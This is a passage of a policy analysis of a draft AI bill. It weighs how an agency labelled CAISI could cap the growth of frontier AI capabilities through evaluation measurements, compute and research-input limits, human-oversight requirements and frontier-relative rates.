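A limit on capabilities applies to what matters, whatever produced the improvement, but somebody has to measure the change between two models. Suppose evaluators give each model a separate random sample of 100 tasks, and both score around 35 percent. The standard error of each score is about 4.8 points, so the standard error of the difference is:

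4.8 × √2 ≈ 6.8 points

If the two models' scores differed by less than about 13 points, evaluators could mistake random variation for growth or miss real growth. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the error. A company could also make its growth look slower by testing the older model thoroughly and the newer one poorly. The company learns the result only after it has built the newer model, when the improvement already exists.

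Limits on inputs work in advance, but efficiency can undo them. If a company's training compute grows by a factor of g each year and its methods become r times more efficient, then:

Growth in effective compute = g × r

If CAISI limited training compute to doubling each year, effective compute would still grow twentyfold a year at Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. To limit that growth to fivefold, CAISI would have to make companies halve their training compute every year. Few companies would accept that, and those with the best methods would still pull ahead.

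However, the word "inputs" is broader than training compute and could include the chips a company uses for experiments, the number of AI agents that work on research, or the computation those agents use. Limiting these would slow the growth in efficiency itself. Existing thresholds leave out most of this computation, but a rule about inputs could cover automated research if it counted the relevant ones. To check compliance, CAISI would need detailed access to a company's computers, since research agents can look much like agents that write ordinary software.

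Requiring human oversight is another way to limit speed. If people had to do a tenth of the work, for example, automation could speed it up at most tenfold. A company could loosen this cap by hiring more reviewers, and the cap would disappear if reviewers approved everything without reading it. A requirement for "meaningful" oversight would therefore need its own test, such as whether reviewers catch errors that an evaluator has planted.

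The wording that Hashim and colleagues quote would have companies "specify" the bounds as well as keep to them. If CAISI had to accept whatever a company proposed, the company could choose a limit too high to slow its growth. If CAISI imposed one rate on everyone, the leading company would keep its lead, because no rival could legally grow faster. CAISI could avoid this by letting companies behind the frontier grow faster, but it would then have to decide where the frontier was.

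Most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take about 3 × 10^24 by then. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Jacobs says that power is for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Limits on growth are supposed to slow a company down before it builds such a model.
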